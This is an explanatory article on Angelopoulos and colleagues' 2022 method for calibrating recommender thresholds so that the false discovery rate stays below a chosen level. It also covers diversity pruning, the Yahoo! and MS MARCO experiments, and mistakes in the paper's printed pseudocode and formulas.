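# Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees (Angelopoulos, Krauth, Bates, Wang and Jordan, 2022)

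## The problem the paper addresses and how it measures error

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that picks a few items from a large stock to show a person, such as films on a streaming service, posts in a feed or web pages in reply to a search. Many recommenders rely on a ranking model, which is trained to estimate which of any two items better suits the user or the query. Ranking models make mistakes, so some of the items shown are poor. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (Angelopoulos et al., 2022) describes a way to limit the average share of poor items. The operator chooses the highest average share that is acceptable, and the method uses labelled examples to find a score threshold that keeps the average below that level with high probability. The method works with any ranking model, and it is "distribution-free" because it works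 with any distribution of data. It requires the labelled examples and the future queries to be independent draws from the same distribution.

### From scores to recommendations

The ranking model's task is called learning to rank. Each query comes with K candidate items, whose true order of relevance is unknown to the recommender. In the paper, the ranking model estimates, for each pair of candidates, the probability that the first is preferable to the second. An item's score is the average of the estimated probabilities that it is preferable to each of the other K − 1 candidates, so it lies between 0 and 1.

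Post-processing then turns the scores into a page of results. As *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the recommender first drops every item whose score is below a threshold λ, then sorts the rest and fills the available slots from the top. A plain top-ten list skips the first step and shows ten items however bad the tenth is.

The operator cannot tell from this procedure how many of the shown items are poor. If the pairwise probabilities were correct, an item with a score of 0.75 would on average beat three quarters of its rivals, but the probabilities are often wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite work from 2021 by Gustavo Penha and Claudia Hauff, who found that neural ranking models are badly calibrated, meaning their probabilities do not match observed frequencies. Bayesian models are one remedy, but Angelopoulos and colleagues object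 that engineers must build them from scratch and make strong assumptions about how users behave.

Even if the probabilities were correct, an item's score would not determine how likely it is to be good. Suppose "good" means being in the top fifth of the candidates. One item has an even chance of being the best or landing exactly in the middle, while another is certain to beat exactly three quarters of the candidates. Both score 0.75, but the first is good half the time and the second never is.

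A model trained to predict watch time could do so very well and still put unwanted videos near the top. In data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, De Toni and colleagues found that the videos users reported had the same distribution of watch time, relative to video length, as the videos they did not report.

Scores give some indication of how difficult a query is. Angelopoulos and colleagues plot them for five search queries and show that they spread widely on easy queries and bunch together on hard ones. A list of fixed length does not adjust to this difference, whereas a list set by a threshold can shrink when few candidates stand out. The paper therefore uses recommended sets whose size varies from query to query.

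### The paper and the methods behind it

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Karl Krauth, Stephen Bates, Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 4 July 2022. Angelopoulos and Krauth contributed equally. The paper appeared in the proceedings of COPA 2023, a symposium on conformal prediction held in Limassol, Cyprus, that September. Papadopoulos, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) list it under "New adaptations" in their *Preface* to the volume. It won the symposium's Alexey Chervonenkis Best Paper Award, according to Bates's list of *Publications and preprints*.

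Angelopoulos et al. argue that recommendations should come with transparent and reliable statistical assessments, because recommenders have reached safety-critical areas such as lifestyle advice to patients. They consider that most deployed systems fall far short of this. For medical diagnosis, where an error can be fatal, they call strong guarantees a prerequisite for using recommenders at all. They also expect that an operator who knows the error rate can pursue other aims, such as variety, without letting quality slip too far.

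The evidence for the factual part of this case is rather thin. The paper cites a requirements study for a lifestyle recommender for elderly people in Germany and Greece, along with a survey of the field, as support for the claim that recommenders are already used in healthcare. It cites three papers from 2016 to 2018, on YouTube, Pinterest and LinkedIn, for the failings of deployed systems. The experiments use search data, so the medical examples explain why the authors want guarantees but don't show that the method is ready for a clinic.

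The method descends from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed between 1996 and 1999, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022). Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, and uses held-out data to make the set large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It controls only this probability, which is called coverage. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to any error measure that never rises as the set grows. For photographs that contain several kinds of object, for instance, they limited the share of true labels that the set missed.

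The share of wrong items in a set is harder to handle because it can rise or fall as the set grows. If a set has one good item and one wrong one, adding another good item lowers the share of wrong items from a half to a third, while adding another wrong one raises it to two thirds. In *Learn then Test*, first posted in 2021, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) removed the restriction to errors that move in only one direction. They treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis and test it on held-out data. One of their examples limits the share of false labels on a photograph.

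The recommender paper extends this example to ranking, with a query in place of the photograph and candidate items in place of the labels. Others had already applied conformal prediction to recommenders, mostly to express uncertainty about predicted ratings or about sets built from implicit feedback. The label "dog" is correct if there is a dog in the photograph, whereas the recommender paper counts an item as good if it outranks enough of the other candidates.

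### The false discovery rate

Write Ŝ for the recommended set, the items that the recommender actually shows for one query, and Y* for the candidates of acceptable quality. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of Ŝ that lies outside Y*. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this proportion over queries:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat{S} \setminus Y^*|}{\max(|\hat{S}|,\,1)}\right]$$

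The numerator is the number of shown items that are not good. The denominator is the number of items shown, or 1 if none are shown, to avoid dividing by zero.

The set of good items, Y*, contains the top m items in the true ranking, where m is a cut-off the analyst chooses. In the experiments, m is 20% of the number of candidates, rounded down.

For example, a query with 20 candidates has an m of 4. If the recommender shows five items with true ranks 1, 3, 4, 7 and 12, two fall outside the top four, so the FDP is 0.4. A second query gets two good items, for an FDP of 0. A third gets one poor item, for an FDP of 1. A fourth gets no items, and its FDP is 0 by convention. The average over the four queries is 0.35. Pooling all the items would give three poor out of eight, or 0.375, whereas the FDR gives each query the same weight however many items it returned.

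The true FDR is an average over every query the recommender might receive, and nobody can observe that. The operator has to estimate it from calibration data, labelled queries kept out of training, and an unlucky sample can make a bad threshold look safe. The guarantee therefore has two parameters. The risk level α is the highest FDR the operator will accept, and the error level δ is the accepted probability that calibration picks a threshold whose FDR exceeds α:

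$$P(\mathrm{FDR} > \alpha) < \delta$$

With α = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, if an operator repeated the calibration many times on fresh samples, the true FDR would exceed 30% in at most one run in ten.

The limit applies to an average, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular query. An FDR of 0.3 could mean that three users in ten see only poor items and the other seven see only good ones. This may not matter much for film suggestions, but it matters a good deal for the diagnostic uses the authors have in mind, because a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis is not helped by accurate results for others. A smaller α makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out.

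### A relative standard of quality

With a cut-off at the top 20%, an item counts as good or poor only relative to the other candidates for the same query. If every candidate page for a search is useless, a recommender that shows exactly the top fifth still has an FDP of zero. If there are ten candidates and all are excellent, only two count as good, so a recommender that shows all ten has an FDP of 0.8. With fewer than five candidates, m rounds down to zero, so no item can count as good and any non-empty set has an FDP of 1.

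A relative standard is easier to defend when an earlier stage of the system has already removed the poor candidates and the remaining job is to find the best of the decent ones. But the method doesn't require a relative standard. The formula works with any definition of Y*, and the calibration needs only an error measure between 0 and 1. Human raters had judged the items in the test data, in one dataset on a scale from 1 to 5, so items graded 4 or above could have counted as good. A query with no good candidates would then have an FDP of 1 unless the recommender showed nothing, which seems closer to what an operator worried about quality would want to know.

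De Toni and colleagues do use an absolute standard. They count an item as unwanted if the user flagged it, for example with a "Do not recommend" button, and the error of a recommended set is the fraction of its items that were flagged. This error can be as low as zero or as high as one, whatever the other candidates were like. The drawback is that people seldom flag anything. De Toni and colleagues analyzed only Kuaishou users who had flagged at least one video, and even among these, about 96% had flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the videos they saw. Many users may just skip what they dislike, as De Toni and colleagues point out, so a count of flags may understate the unwanted content.

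### Empty sets

The 1 in the denominator has a large effect on what the FDR measures, because an empty set, which contains no poor items, enters the average as a perfect result. A recommender that never shows anything therefore has an FDR of zero. Now consider a recommender that returns nothing for 60% of queries and, for the other 40%, returns sets in which 70% of the items are poor. Its FDR is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which is within a limit of α = 0.3, even though the people who see any recommendations see mostly poor ones.

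Showing nothing can be the right response to a hard query. Angelopoulos and colleagues interpret a small set as a sign that the model cannot identify high-quality items with confidence, and an empty set is the limiting case. But because the FDR averages over all queries, each empty set allows more poor items elsewhere before the FDR reaches α. An operator who records how often the recommender returns nothing can correct for this by dividing the FDR by the share of queries that got at least one item. In this example, that gives 0.28 / 0.4 = 0.7.

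*Learn then Test* already uses a stricter measure in its selective classification example, where an image classifier either names one class or abstains. The paper defines the error as the probability of a wrong answer given that the classifier answers, so abstentions don't count. Measured the same way, the recommender above has an error of 0.7 and fails at any α below that. The stricter measure leaves less data for the estimate, because only queries with a non-empty set contribute. In the classification example, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 images and excluded any threshold at which the classifier answered for fewer than 25 of them.

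## How the threshold is calibrated and what the tests showed

### The item score and the family of sets

Calibration starts from a finished ranking model and its estimates π̂ᵢⱼ of the probability that item i is preferable to item j. In symbols, the score of item i is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \hat{\pi}_{i,j}$$

The two estimates for a pair should add up to 1. When they do, a query's scores always average one half, whether its candidates are all excellent or all useless, and queries differ only in how spread out their scores are.

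Write T_λ for the recommended set at threshold λ:

$$T_\lambda = \{\, i : s_i \geq \lambda \,\}$$

Lowering the threshold λ can add items to a set but never removes any. At 0.99 most sets are likely to be empty or nearly so, while at 0.01 they contain almost every candidate. An operator will usually want the lowest safe threshold, because it shows users the most items. Angelopoulos and colleagues search for it among 99 values, from 0.99 down to 0.01. The search works even if the model's estimates are inaccurate, but poor estimates give good and bad items similar scores, so the search ends early with small sets.

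### Testing one threshold

The null hypothesis for each threshold is that its FDR is above α. The operator treats the threshold as unsafe until the calibration data give good reason to reject this hypothesis. To test it, the operator averages the FDP of T_λ over the n calibration queries.

An average just below α isn't enough, because the sample may be a lucky one. Hoeffding's inequality says how much luck to allow for. If n independent values all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of its expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the safety margin, so a threshold passes if

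$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{FDP}_i + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} < \alpha$$

The margin depends only on n and δ. The inequality holds for any values between 0 and 1, so the method needs no assumption about the ranking model or the distribution of the data.

### From strict thresholds to loose ones

The operator tests the thresholds in decreasing order, stops at the first one that fails and uses the one before it. Suppose α is 0.30 and the margin is 0.012, so the average FDP has to be below 0.288. If it is 0.279 at λ = 0.72, 0.286 at 0.71 and 0.291 at 0.70, the recommender will use 0.71.

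The paper's pseudocode contains a mistake. It sets the running estimate of the error to 1, then loops while the estimate is at most α. For any α below 1, the loop never runs, and the last line returns a threshold one step above 1. No item can reach that threshold, so the recommender would show nothing. Starting the estimate at 0 fixes the loop. The July 2022 preprint has the same line. The paper's description in words is correct, and the loop as printed cannot have produced the non-empty sets in the experiments.

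The stopping rule limits the risk of error from running many tests. Each test has up to a 10% chance of passing a bad threshold (if δ = 0.1), so an operator who ran all 99 tests and picked the lowest threshold that passed would have many chances to pick a bad one by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 8,000 calibration queries, that would widen the margin from 0.012 to 0.021. Fixed sequence testing uses the full δ for every test, provided that the operator fixes the order without looking at the calibration data and stops at the first failure.

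The saving can be small in practice. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues compared fixed sequence testing with Bonferroni for labelling photographs, with α = 0.5. The median set had six labels under fixed sequence testing and five under Bonferroni, and the sizes at the 75th, 90th and 99th percentiles were identical.

### Why the error can fall as the set grows

A query might have three candidates, a poor one with a score of 0.9 and two good ones with scores of 0.8 and 0.7.

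| Threshold λ | Items shown | FDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 |
| 0.85 | poor | 1 |
| 0.75 | poor, good | 1/2 |
| 0.65 | poor, good, good | 1/3 |

As λ decreases, the FDP jumps from 0 to 1 and then falls. Averaging over thousands of queries smooths out such jumps, but the average can still go up and down, so the earlier guarantee by Bates and colleagues does not apply directly.

Fixed sequence testing remains valid even when the FDR both rises and falls along the list of thresholds. A threshold is bad if its true FDR exceeds α. If the list contains no bad threshold, the procedure cannot choose one. Otherwise, the position of the first bad threshold depends on the ranking model and the distribution of queries, not on the calibration sample, so testing it is a single test of a fixed hypothesis. By Hoeffding's inequality, it passes with probability at most δ. The procedure tests the thresholds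 in order, stops at the first failure and chooses only from those that passed, so it can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one passed. The probability of choosing a bad threshold is therefore at most δ.

The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because they all use the same calibration queries. It also doesn't depend on how the FDR behaves after the first bad threshold.

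If the FDR goes up and down as the threshold λ is lowered, the operator can end up with smaller sets than necessary. For example, if the FDR rises above α at λ = 0.8 and drops well below it again at 0.6, the procedure will normally stop near 0.8 and never reach the better threshold. *Learn then Test* offers a variant that starts from several points on the list and divides δ among them. With 20 starting points and 8,000 queries, the margin grows from 0.012 to 0.018. The recommender paper uses a single start, on the view that the FDR mostly rises as the threshold comes down.

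### Two different error rates

The procedure involves two error rates that are easy to confuse, partly because "false discovery rate" is itself a term from multiple testing. In this paper the discoveries are recommended items, and α applies to the errors among them. The parameter δ limits the family-wise error rate of the threshold tests, which is the probability of wrongly passing even one bad threshold.

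If calibration picks a bad threshold, the FDR stays above α as long as that threshold is in use, and the calibration data don't show the problem.

With 8,000 queries, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 widens the margin only from 0.012 to 0.017. But halving the margin at the same δ takes four times as many labelled queries.

### How much the safety margin costs

The margin is small in both of the paper's experiments, which use δ = 0.1. With n = 8,000 and α = 0.30, the margin is √(2.303/16,000), or about 0.012, so a threshold passes if its average FDP is below about 0.288. With n = 1,500 and α = 0.50, the margin is about 0.028, so the average has to be below about 0.472.

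The same margin matters much more when α is small. With 8,000 queries, it takes up almost a quarter of the permitted error at α = 0.05, and at α = 0.01 no threshold can pass, even if the calibration data contain no errors. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than necessary here because it allows for values that vary as much as fair coin tosses, and values between 0 and 1 that average 0.05 cannot vary that much.

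*Learn then Test* uses a tighter test, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. Write R̂ for the average FDP on the calibration data. For R̂ below α, the threshold passes if the following p-value is at most δ:

$$p = \min\left( e^{-n\,h(\hat{R},\,\alpha)},\; e \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \leq \lceil n\hat{R} \rceil\big) \right)$$

$$h(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The exponential term accounts for how close α is to zero. The other term compares the result with the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. At α = 0.05 and n = 8,000, the exponential term alone cuts the margin from 0.012 to about 0.005, and the coin-toss term cuts it slightly further. At α = 0.30, the margin falls only to about 0.009. The recommender paper presents its algorithm with the Hoeffding margin and notes that any valid upper confidence bound can replace it. For medical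 uses, where α would presumably have to be low, the tighter bound would be the sensible choice.

### The two experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on two public collections of web searches. The first comes from a 2010 Yahoo! competition. According to *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011), it has 36,251 queries drawn at random from the search engine's logs, and professional editors judged each page. A frequent query can appear several times, so an average over the dataset reflects how often people make each search. The second is MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of Bing queries, each with 100 candidate documents. On this dataset, the model re-ranks documents already selected by a system that uses less computation.

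| | Yahoo! | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for training | 13,045 | 10,000 |
| Queries for calibration | 8,000 | 1,500 |
| Queries for testing | 5,045 | 8,500 |
| Candidates per query | about 24 on average in the full dataset | 100 |
| Risk level α | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Error level δ | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The ranking model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Angelopoulos and colleagues trained it once per dataset with LambdaRank, which learns from pairs of items and gives more weight to pairs whose order matters more for the quality of the whole ranking. They then split the remaining queries at random into a calibration set and a test set, chose a threshold on the first and measured the FDR on the second. They repeated this 100 times with new splits.

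In the resulting histograms, the FDR stays close to α and exceeds it no more often than δ allows. On the Yahoo! data, the plotted values lie roughly between 0.28 and 0.30. The authors conclude that the procedure is "not conservative". That is fair with respect to α, but the procedure is quite conservative about δ. Even if the FDP varied as much as possible from query to query, under the normal approximation the chance of choosing a threshold whose FDR exceeds α would be about 1% for the Yahoo! settings and 2% for MS MARCO, compared with the 10% that the authors allowed.

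The test confirms that the procedure works as the theory predicts, but this evidence is limited. Random splitting guarantees that calibration and test queries come from the same source, so the experiments couldn't have shown what happens when the data change. They also didn't compare the procedure with simpler rules, such as a list of fixed length or a threshold chosen without a safety margin. Without the margin, the error rate would exceed α in about half of all calibrations, and a direct comparison would have shown what the margin achieves.

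The chosen risk limits of 30% and 50% are well below the error rate of random selection. With the cut-off at the top 20%, items picked at random would be wrong 80% of the time on MS MARCO, and slightly more often on the Yahoo! data because the cut-off rounds down. The limits are still far from what most people would call reliable, since half of the items in an average set on MS MARCO may be poor.

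Set sizes varied widely on the Yahoo! data, where the histogram's scale reaches 20 items, and less on MS MARCO, where it reaches 8. Each histogram covers 100 queries, because each repetition added the size of one randomly chosen set. The guarantee does not limit how many good items a set leaves out. For MS MARCO, 20 of the 100 documents count as good, so a set of eight documents, half of them good, misses 16 good ones.

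The authors also checked whether errors concentrate in sets of a particular size. They sorted the test queries into four groups by the quartiles of set size and computed the FDR in each. Equal values would suggest that the method is not systematically worse for short or long lists. They plot the four values as bars but don't discuss them. The comparison is harder to interpret because the group with the shortest sets includes any empty ones, which count as error-free, and because a query whose set size falls exactly on the boundary between two groups counts in both. Errors could also be spread evenly over set sizes but concentrated in one kind of query, such as medical ones. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend checking whichever groups matter for the application.

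### Gaps in the description of the data

The calculations assume a complete ranking of the candidates, which neither dataset seems to provide. Yahoo!'s editors used five grades. In the larger part of the Yahoo! dataset, which covers US searches, Chapelle and Chang report that 1.7% of pages were "perfect", 3.9% "excellent", 22.3% "good", 50.2% "fair" and 21.9% "bad". The top two grades make up 5.6% of pages and the top three 27.9%, so a cut at 20% typically falls among pages graded "good". Some of these pages count as good items and others as errors, and the paper doesn't explain how the authors broke the ties.

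This can matter a lot for a single query. Suppose that 20 candidates include one excellent page, six good ones and 13 fair ones. The top group holds four pages, so it includes only three of the six good ones. A recommender that shows the seven best pages then has an FDP of 3/7, or 43%, even though the editors rated all seven good or excellent. An absolute standard of quality would avoid this problem.

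The labels in MS MARCO are much sparser. Microsoft says the training data usually has one positive document per query, and even that label was transferred from a judgment about a passage in the document. One label cannot determine which 20 documents out of 100 are the best. The paper says that human raters determined the quality of the responses, but something else must have determined most of the other 19 documents. If they were chosen arbitrarily, chance decided many of the errors, and if they were chosen by the earlier system's ranking, the experiment mostly measured agreement with that system. The guarantee holds either way, because it applies to whatever ranking the operator supplies, but an FDR of 50% would mean something different in each case.

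The description of the network is also incomplete. The paper gives an input size of 700, which matches the 700 features in the Yahoo! data. For MS MARCO, Angelopoulos et al. used the language model DistilBERT to turn each query and each document into a list of 768 numbers, then joined the two lists to make 1,536 inputs. The paper mentions no step that reduces these to 700, so the figure may apply only to the Yahoo! network. This omission doesn't affect the proof, but it would make the MS MARCO result hard to reproduce from the paper alone.

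The choice of score is also open to question. In the published version, but not the preprint, Angelopoulos and colleagues call their way of constructing the sets "essentially arbitrary" and see no reason to think it is the best one. The proof works for any score the operator fixes before calibration. A score that estimated an item's chance of being in the top 20% would fit the error measure more closely than the average over rivals does, and might allow larger sets at the same α. The authors compare the situation to conformal prediction, where researchers have worked hard to find better scores, and expect similar room for improvement here.

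## Adding diversity without losing the guarantee

A recommended set can stay within its FDR limit and still be repetitive, because the FDR measures the proportion of poor items, not how similar the good ones are. Someone who searches for "floor" may mean part of a building or the mathematical function that rounds numbers down, and a page of good results about floorboards doesn't help if they mean the function. Angelopoulos and colleagues use diversity as their main example of a second goal that an operator can pursue while calibration controls the FDR.

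### A weight or a limit

Recommenders usually handle the two goals by adding them together. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, give the general form, in which the recommender looks for the set S that maximizes

$$(1-w)\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\mathrm{rel}(i) + w\,\mathrm{div}(S)$$

Here rel(i) is the estimated relevance of item i, div(S) is a measure of diversity, and the weight w sets the balance between them. Maximal marginal relevance, a method from 1998, builds such a set one item at a time. It is still in use. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) includes it in an account of how production systems re-rank results, and *QD-Rec* (2026) uses it as a baseline.

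The weight w is hard to choose. Relevance and distance have different units, so an operator can't tell from a weight of 0.3 how many poor items people will see. If an engineer doubles all the distances, the same weight puts twice as much emphasis on diversity.

Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit on errors instead and maximize diversity within it:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Diversity}(D_\lambda(X))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(\mathrm{FDR}(D_\lambda) > \alpha\big) < \delta$$

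X is a query with its candidates, and D_λ(X) is the diversified set at threshold λ. The risk level α means the same thing whatever the units of the diversity measure. The operator still has to choose that measure and M, the maximum number of items a page can show.

### Pruning before calibration

For a given threshold λ, the procedure collects every item that scores at least λ. If there are more than M items, it removes the one that contributes least to diversity, and repeats this until M remain.

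Ideally the recommender would find the most diverse subset of M items, but there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 items from 100. Removing one item at a time takes fewer than 5,000 evaluations, though it sometimes misses the best subset.

Calibration then works as before, except that the operator prunes each calibration query's set before computing its FDP. For a new query, the operator forms the set at the chosen threshold and prunes it the same way.

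Taking the lowest threshold that passes also makes sense for diversity, because a lower threshold gives a larger pool, and the most diverse subset of a larger pool is at least as diverse as that of a smaller one. Removing items one at a time doesn't always find that subset, so a slightly higher threshold may sometimes do better. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in *Learn then Test* that the operator may choose any threshold that passed, even by comparing the diversity each one gives on the same calibration data.

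### Why the order matters

The guarantee still holds with pruning because the tests require only an FDP between 0 and 1 for each calibration query and a rule that turns queries into sets the same way during calibration and afterwards. Pruning is part of that rule. It can use the scores and the item features but not the true ranking, which is unknown for new queries, and the operator must choose the pruning method before looking at the calibration data.

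The guarantee holds even for a bad pruning rule. Suppose the recommender kept the M lowest-scoring items above the threshold. The calibration sets would contain more errors, so the tests would stop at a higher threshold and users would see fewer items, but the FDR would still stay below α with the guaranteed probability. Maximal marginal relevance with a fixed weight would also be a valid pruning rule, so an operator who likes that method can keep it and add the guarantee.

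Pruning makes the FDR less predictable as the threshold falls. Sets no longer only gain items, because a newly admitted item can replace an old one, and a poor item may replace a good one. Fixed sequence testing still works because it doesn't require the error to move in one direction.

Pruning the sets after calibration would forfeit the guarantee. Suppose ten items pass the threshold for a query. Seven are good and closely related, and three are off topic, so the FDP is 0.3. A rule that keeps the three most widely spaced items may well keep the three off-topic ones, which raises the FDP to 1. If this happened often, the FDR could be far above α even though the calibration was correct for the unpruned sets.

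In *Diversifying conformal selections*, Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025) make the same point about choosing drug compounds or job applicants from a single batch, and show how to prune afterwards. Each candidate gets an "e-value", a measure of evidence that is rarely large for a poor candidate. If the batch has m candidates, a selection R is acceptable when every member has an e-value of at least m/(α|R|). With 100 candidates and α = 0.1, a selection of 50 needs e-values of at least 20, while a selection of 10 needs at least 100. Pruning therefore raises the evidence required of the remaining candidates. Their guarantee covers the average FDP over repeated batches and has no separate δ.

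### Two mistakes in the printed formulas

The pseudocode for pruning does the opposite of what the text describes. At each step it tries removing each item in turn, and then removes the one whose absence leaves the *least* diverse set. Take three items at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line, with room for two:

| Item removed | Items left | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 and 10 | 10 |
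| 10 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The procedure described in the text removes the item at 1, which adds least to the spread, but the pseudocode removes the item at 10 and keeps two near-duplicates. Reversing the comparison and starting the running value at minus infinity instead of infinity would fix the error. An engineer has to correct it in both the calibration pseudocode and the version for new queries, because correcting only one would mean calibrating one recommender and running another.

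The diversity formula has a separate problem. Each item j has an embedding E⁽ʲ⁾, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the paper defines

$$\mathrm{Diversity}(S) = \frac{\sum_{j,j' \in S} \lVert E^{(j)} - E^{(j')} \rVert_2}{\max(M,\,|S|)}$$

This score divides the sum of distances over pairs by the number of items, although the text calls it the average distance between items. If M is 3 and a set has six items, all at distance 1 from each other, the sum over ordered pairs is 30 and the score is 30/6 = 5. Any three of those items score 6/3 = 2, even though they are just as far apart.

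Pruning to M items always lowers this score, unless all the items are identical. For any item t in a set of n items, the triangle inequality implies that the distance between two other items is at most the sum of their distances to t. Adding this up over all such pairs shows that the pairs involving t make up at least 1/(n − 1) of the total distance. Removing t therefore reduces the numerator by at least that fraction, but the denominator by only 1/n.

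The reported gains are therefore impossible under the printed formula and must have been computed with a different normalization. The obvious candidate is a true average over pairs, which would give both the six items and the three items a score of 1. The pruning code must also have differed from the printed version, because removing the most distant item can never raise a true average. Neither mistake affects the FDR guarantee, which holds for any pruning rule and any measure of diversity.

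Even a true average can favor duplicates over a distinct item. Suppose five items lie at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 on a line, and there is room for four. The average distance is 6.7 without the middle item and 5.8 without one of the duplicates, so the rule drops the middle item and keeps both pairs of duplicates. Ohsaka and Togashi found the same tendency in data on films and Amazon products. They conclude that average distance is a poor choice for diversifying recommendations, and that maximizing the smallest distance between any two items often works better. An operator could switch to the smallest distance and recalibrate.

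### What the experiments found

The main test used the Yahoo! data with α = 0.30, δ = 0.10 and M = 3. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that pruning changed 40% of the sets and raised average diversity by 15%. Most of the final sets had three items, and the FDR stayed just under 0.30.

For the sweeps over α and M, the authors averaged the improvement only over sets that pruning had changed. If they computed the 15% gain in the same way, the average improvement over all queries was about 6%.

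The comparison also favors pruning because it sets the three remaining items against everything that passed the threshold, not against the three highest-scoring items, which a page with room for three would otherwise have shown. The top three would probably have included fewer poor items, and the paper doesn't report how the two choices differ in diversity or accuracy.

The authors then varied α. A looser limit lets more items through, so there are more sets to prune and more choice within each. At the loosest limit, the recommender would show the M most diverse of all the candidates, regardless of quality. The measured gains in diversity don't rise steadily with α, which the authors attribute to statistical noise and to removing items one at a time.

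The gains were smaller on MS MARCO, around 5% at most compared with about 15% on the Yahoo! data. Few MS MARCO sets were long enough to need pruning, and no more than about 15% of the sets were changed by it. If each repetition again contributed a single query, the estimate for each α is based on at most 15 or so pruned sets.

On the Yahoo! data, with α still at 0.30, values of M from 2 to 9 gave gains of roughly 5% to 15%. A larger M has two opposing effects, since it exempts the shorter sets, where pruning had few items to choose from, but also removes fewer items from the longer ones.

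The paper illustrates the benefit with a search about microwaving a potato. The model's top three results describe very similar methods, while the diversified set includes a recipe that finishes the potato in the oven, which the authors suggest might taste better.

No users judged the results, and diversity here means only distance between embeddings. The Yahoo! features are anonymized, so readers can't check what a large distance between two pages represents. The measure can also favor irrelevant pages, since they may be far from all the relevant ones and the 30% limit allows some of them. *ACS* (2025), a method for selecting candidates such as drugs, avoids this by measuring similarity only among correctly selected candidates.

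The right amount of diversity may also differ between users. In *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation*, Réda, Rigaux and colleagues (2026) increase diversity for users who respond well to it and reduce it for those who don't. Angelopoulos et al. (2022) use the same threshold and M for everyone.

### Several goals at once

Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest going further by requiring both a minimum level of diversity and a maximum FDR while optimizing a third quantity. *Learn then Test* already covers this case. The operator computes a p-value for each limit and uses the largest, so a setting passes only if it meets every limit. In one example, Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned three thresholds of an object detector to control how many objects it found, how well it outlined them and how reliably it named them.

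Several thresholds can be combined in many ways, and there may be no obvious order in which to test the combinations. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) address this by splitting the calibration data in two. They use the first part to find the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on every goal, and to rank these by how likely they are to pass. They then run fixed sequence testing on the second part, in that order. Among the settings that pass, they pick the one that does best on the goals that have no set limit.

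They tested the method on BERT, a language model that can run faster if it skips some words, layers or attention heads. This gave 6,480 combinations of three thresholds. They aimed to save as much computation as possible while limiting the loss of accuracy. On all five text classification tasks, Pareto Testing saved more computation than the other methods that guaranteed the limit. When they instead chose the best setting that met the limit on the calibration data, it broke the limit on new data more than the permitted 10% of the time.

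A recommender could use Pareto Testing to tune λ, M and a diversity weight together. With only λ to tune, Pareto Testing would waste data, because the order in which to test values of λ is already clear. Setting aside half of 8,000 queries to find that order would widen the Hoeffding margin from 0.012 to 0.017.

The method can also fail to narrow the search. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies filters in which relaxing each threshold lowers its corresponding risk, and finds that every setting then lies on the frontier. It sets the thresholds one at a time in order of priority, for example safety first and diversity second. This approach doesn't carry over directly because the FDR can rise or fall as a threshold is relaxed.

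### Fairness as a second goal

Recent work on fairness has mostly not used these tests. *FACTER* (2025), designed for recommenders built on large language models, adds a fairness penalty to the score it calibrates. The operator again has to choose a number with no direct meaning, in this case the weight of the penalty.

*CUGF* (Bisht, Gong and Xu, 2025) does set a limit: the average loss for more active and less active users may differ by at most η. The method looks for recommended sets that include the item the user wants with a chosen probability. With η = 0.2, the gap stayed within the limit for all five models tested, on Amazon and MovieLens data. But the sets were large, averaging 31 to 50 items out of only about 51 candidates per user.

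The authors describe the fairness limit as strictly guaranteed, but their algorithm doesn't justify that claim. It adjusts the thresholds until the gap on the calibration data is below η, without accounting for the possibility that the gap is below η only by chance.

*Learn then Test* could provide a related guarantee. The operator would test the FDR separately for each group and accept a threshold only if every group passed. Smaller groups need larger margins, so the threshold may have to be stricter for everyone. For example, a group with 800 of the 8,000 calibration queries has a margin of 0.038, compared with 0.012 for the full set.

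## What the guarantee would require in a running recommender

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method only on stored search data. The later recommender papers discussed below also rely on stored data, and nobody appears to have reported running the method, or a closely related one, on a live service. A live service must fill a page, needs a steady supply of labels, and serves people whose behavior changes, partly because of what it shows them.

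### Pages with a fixed number of slots

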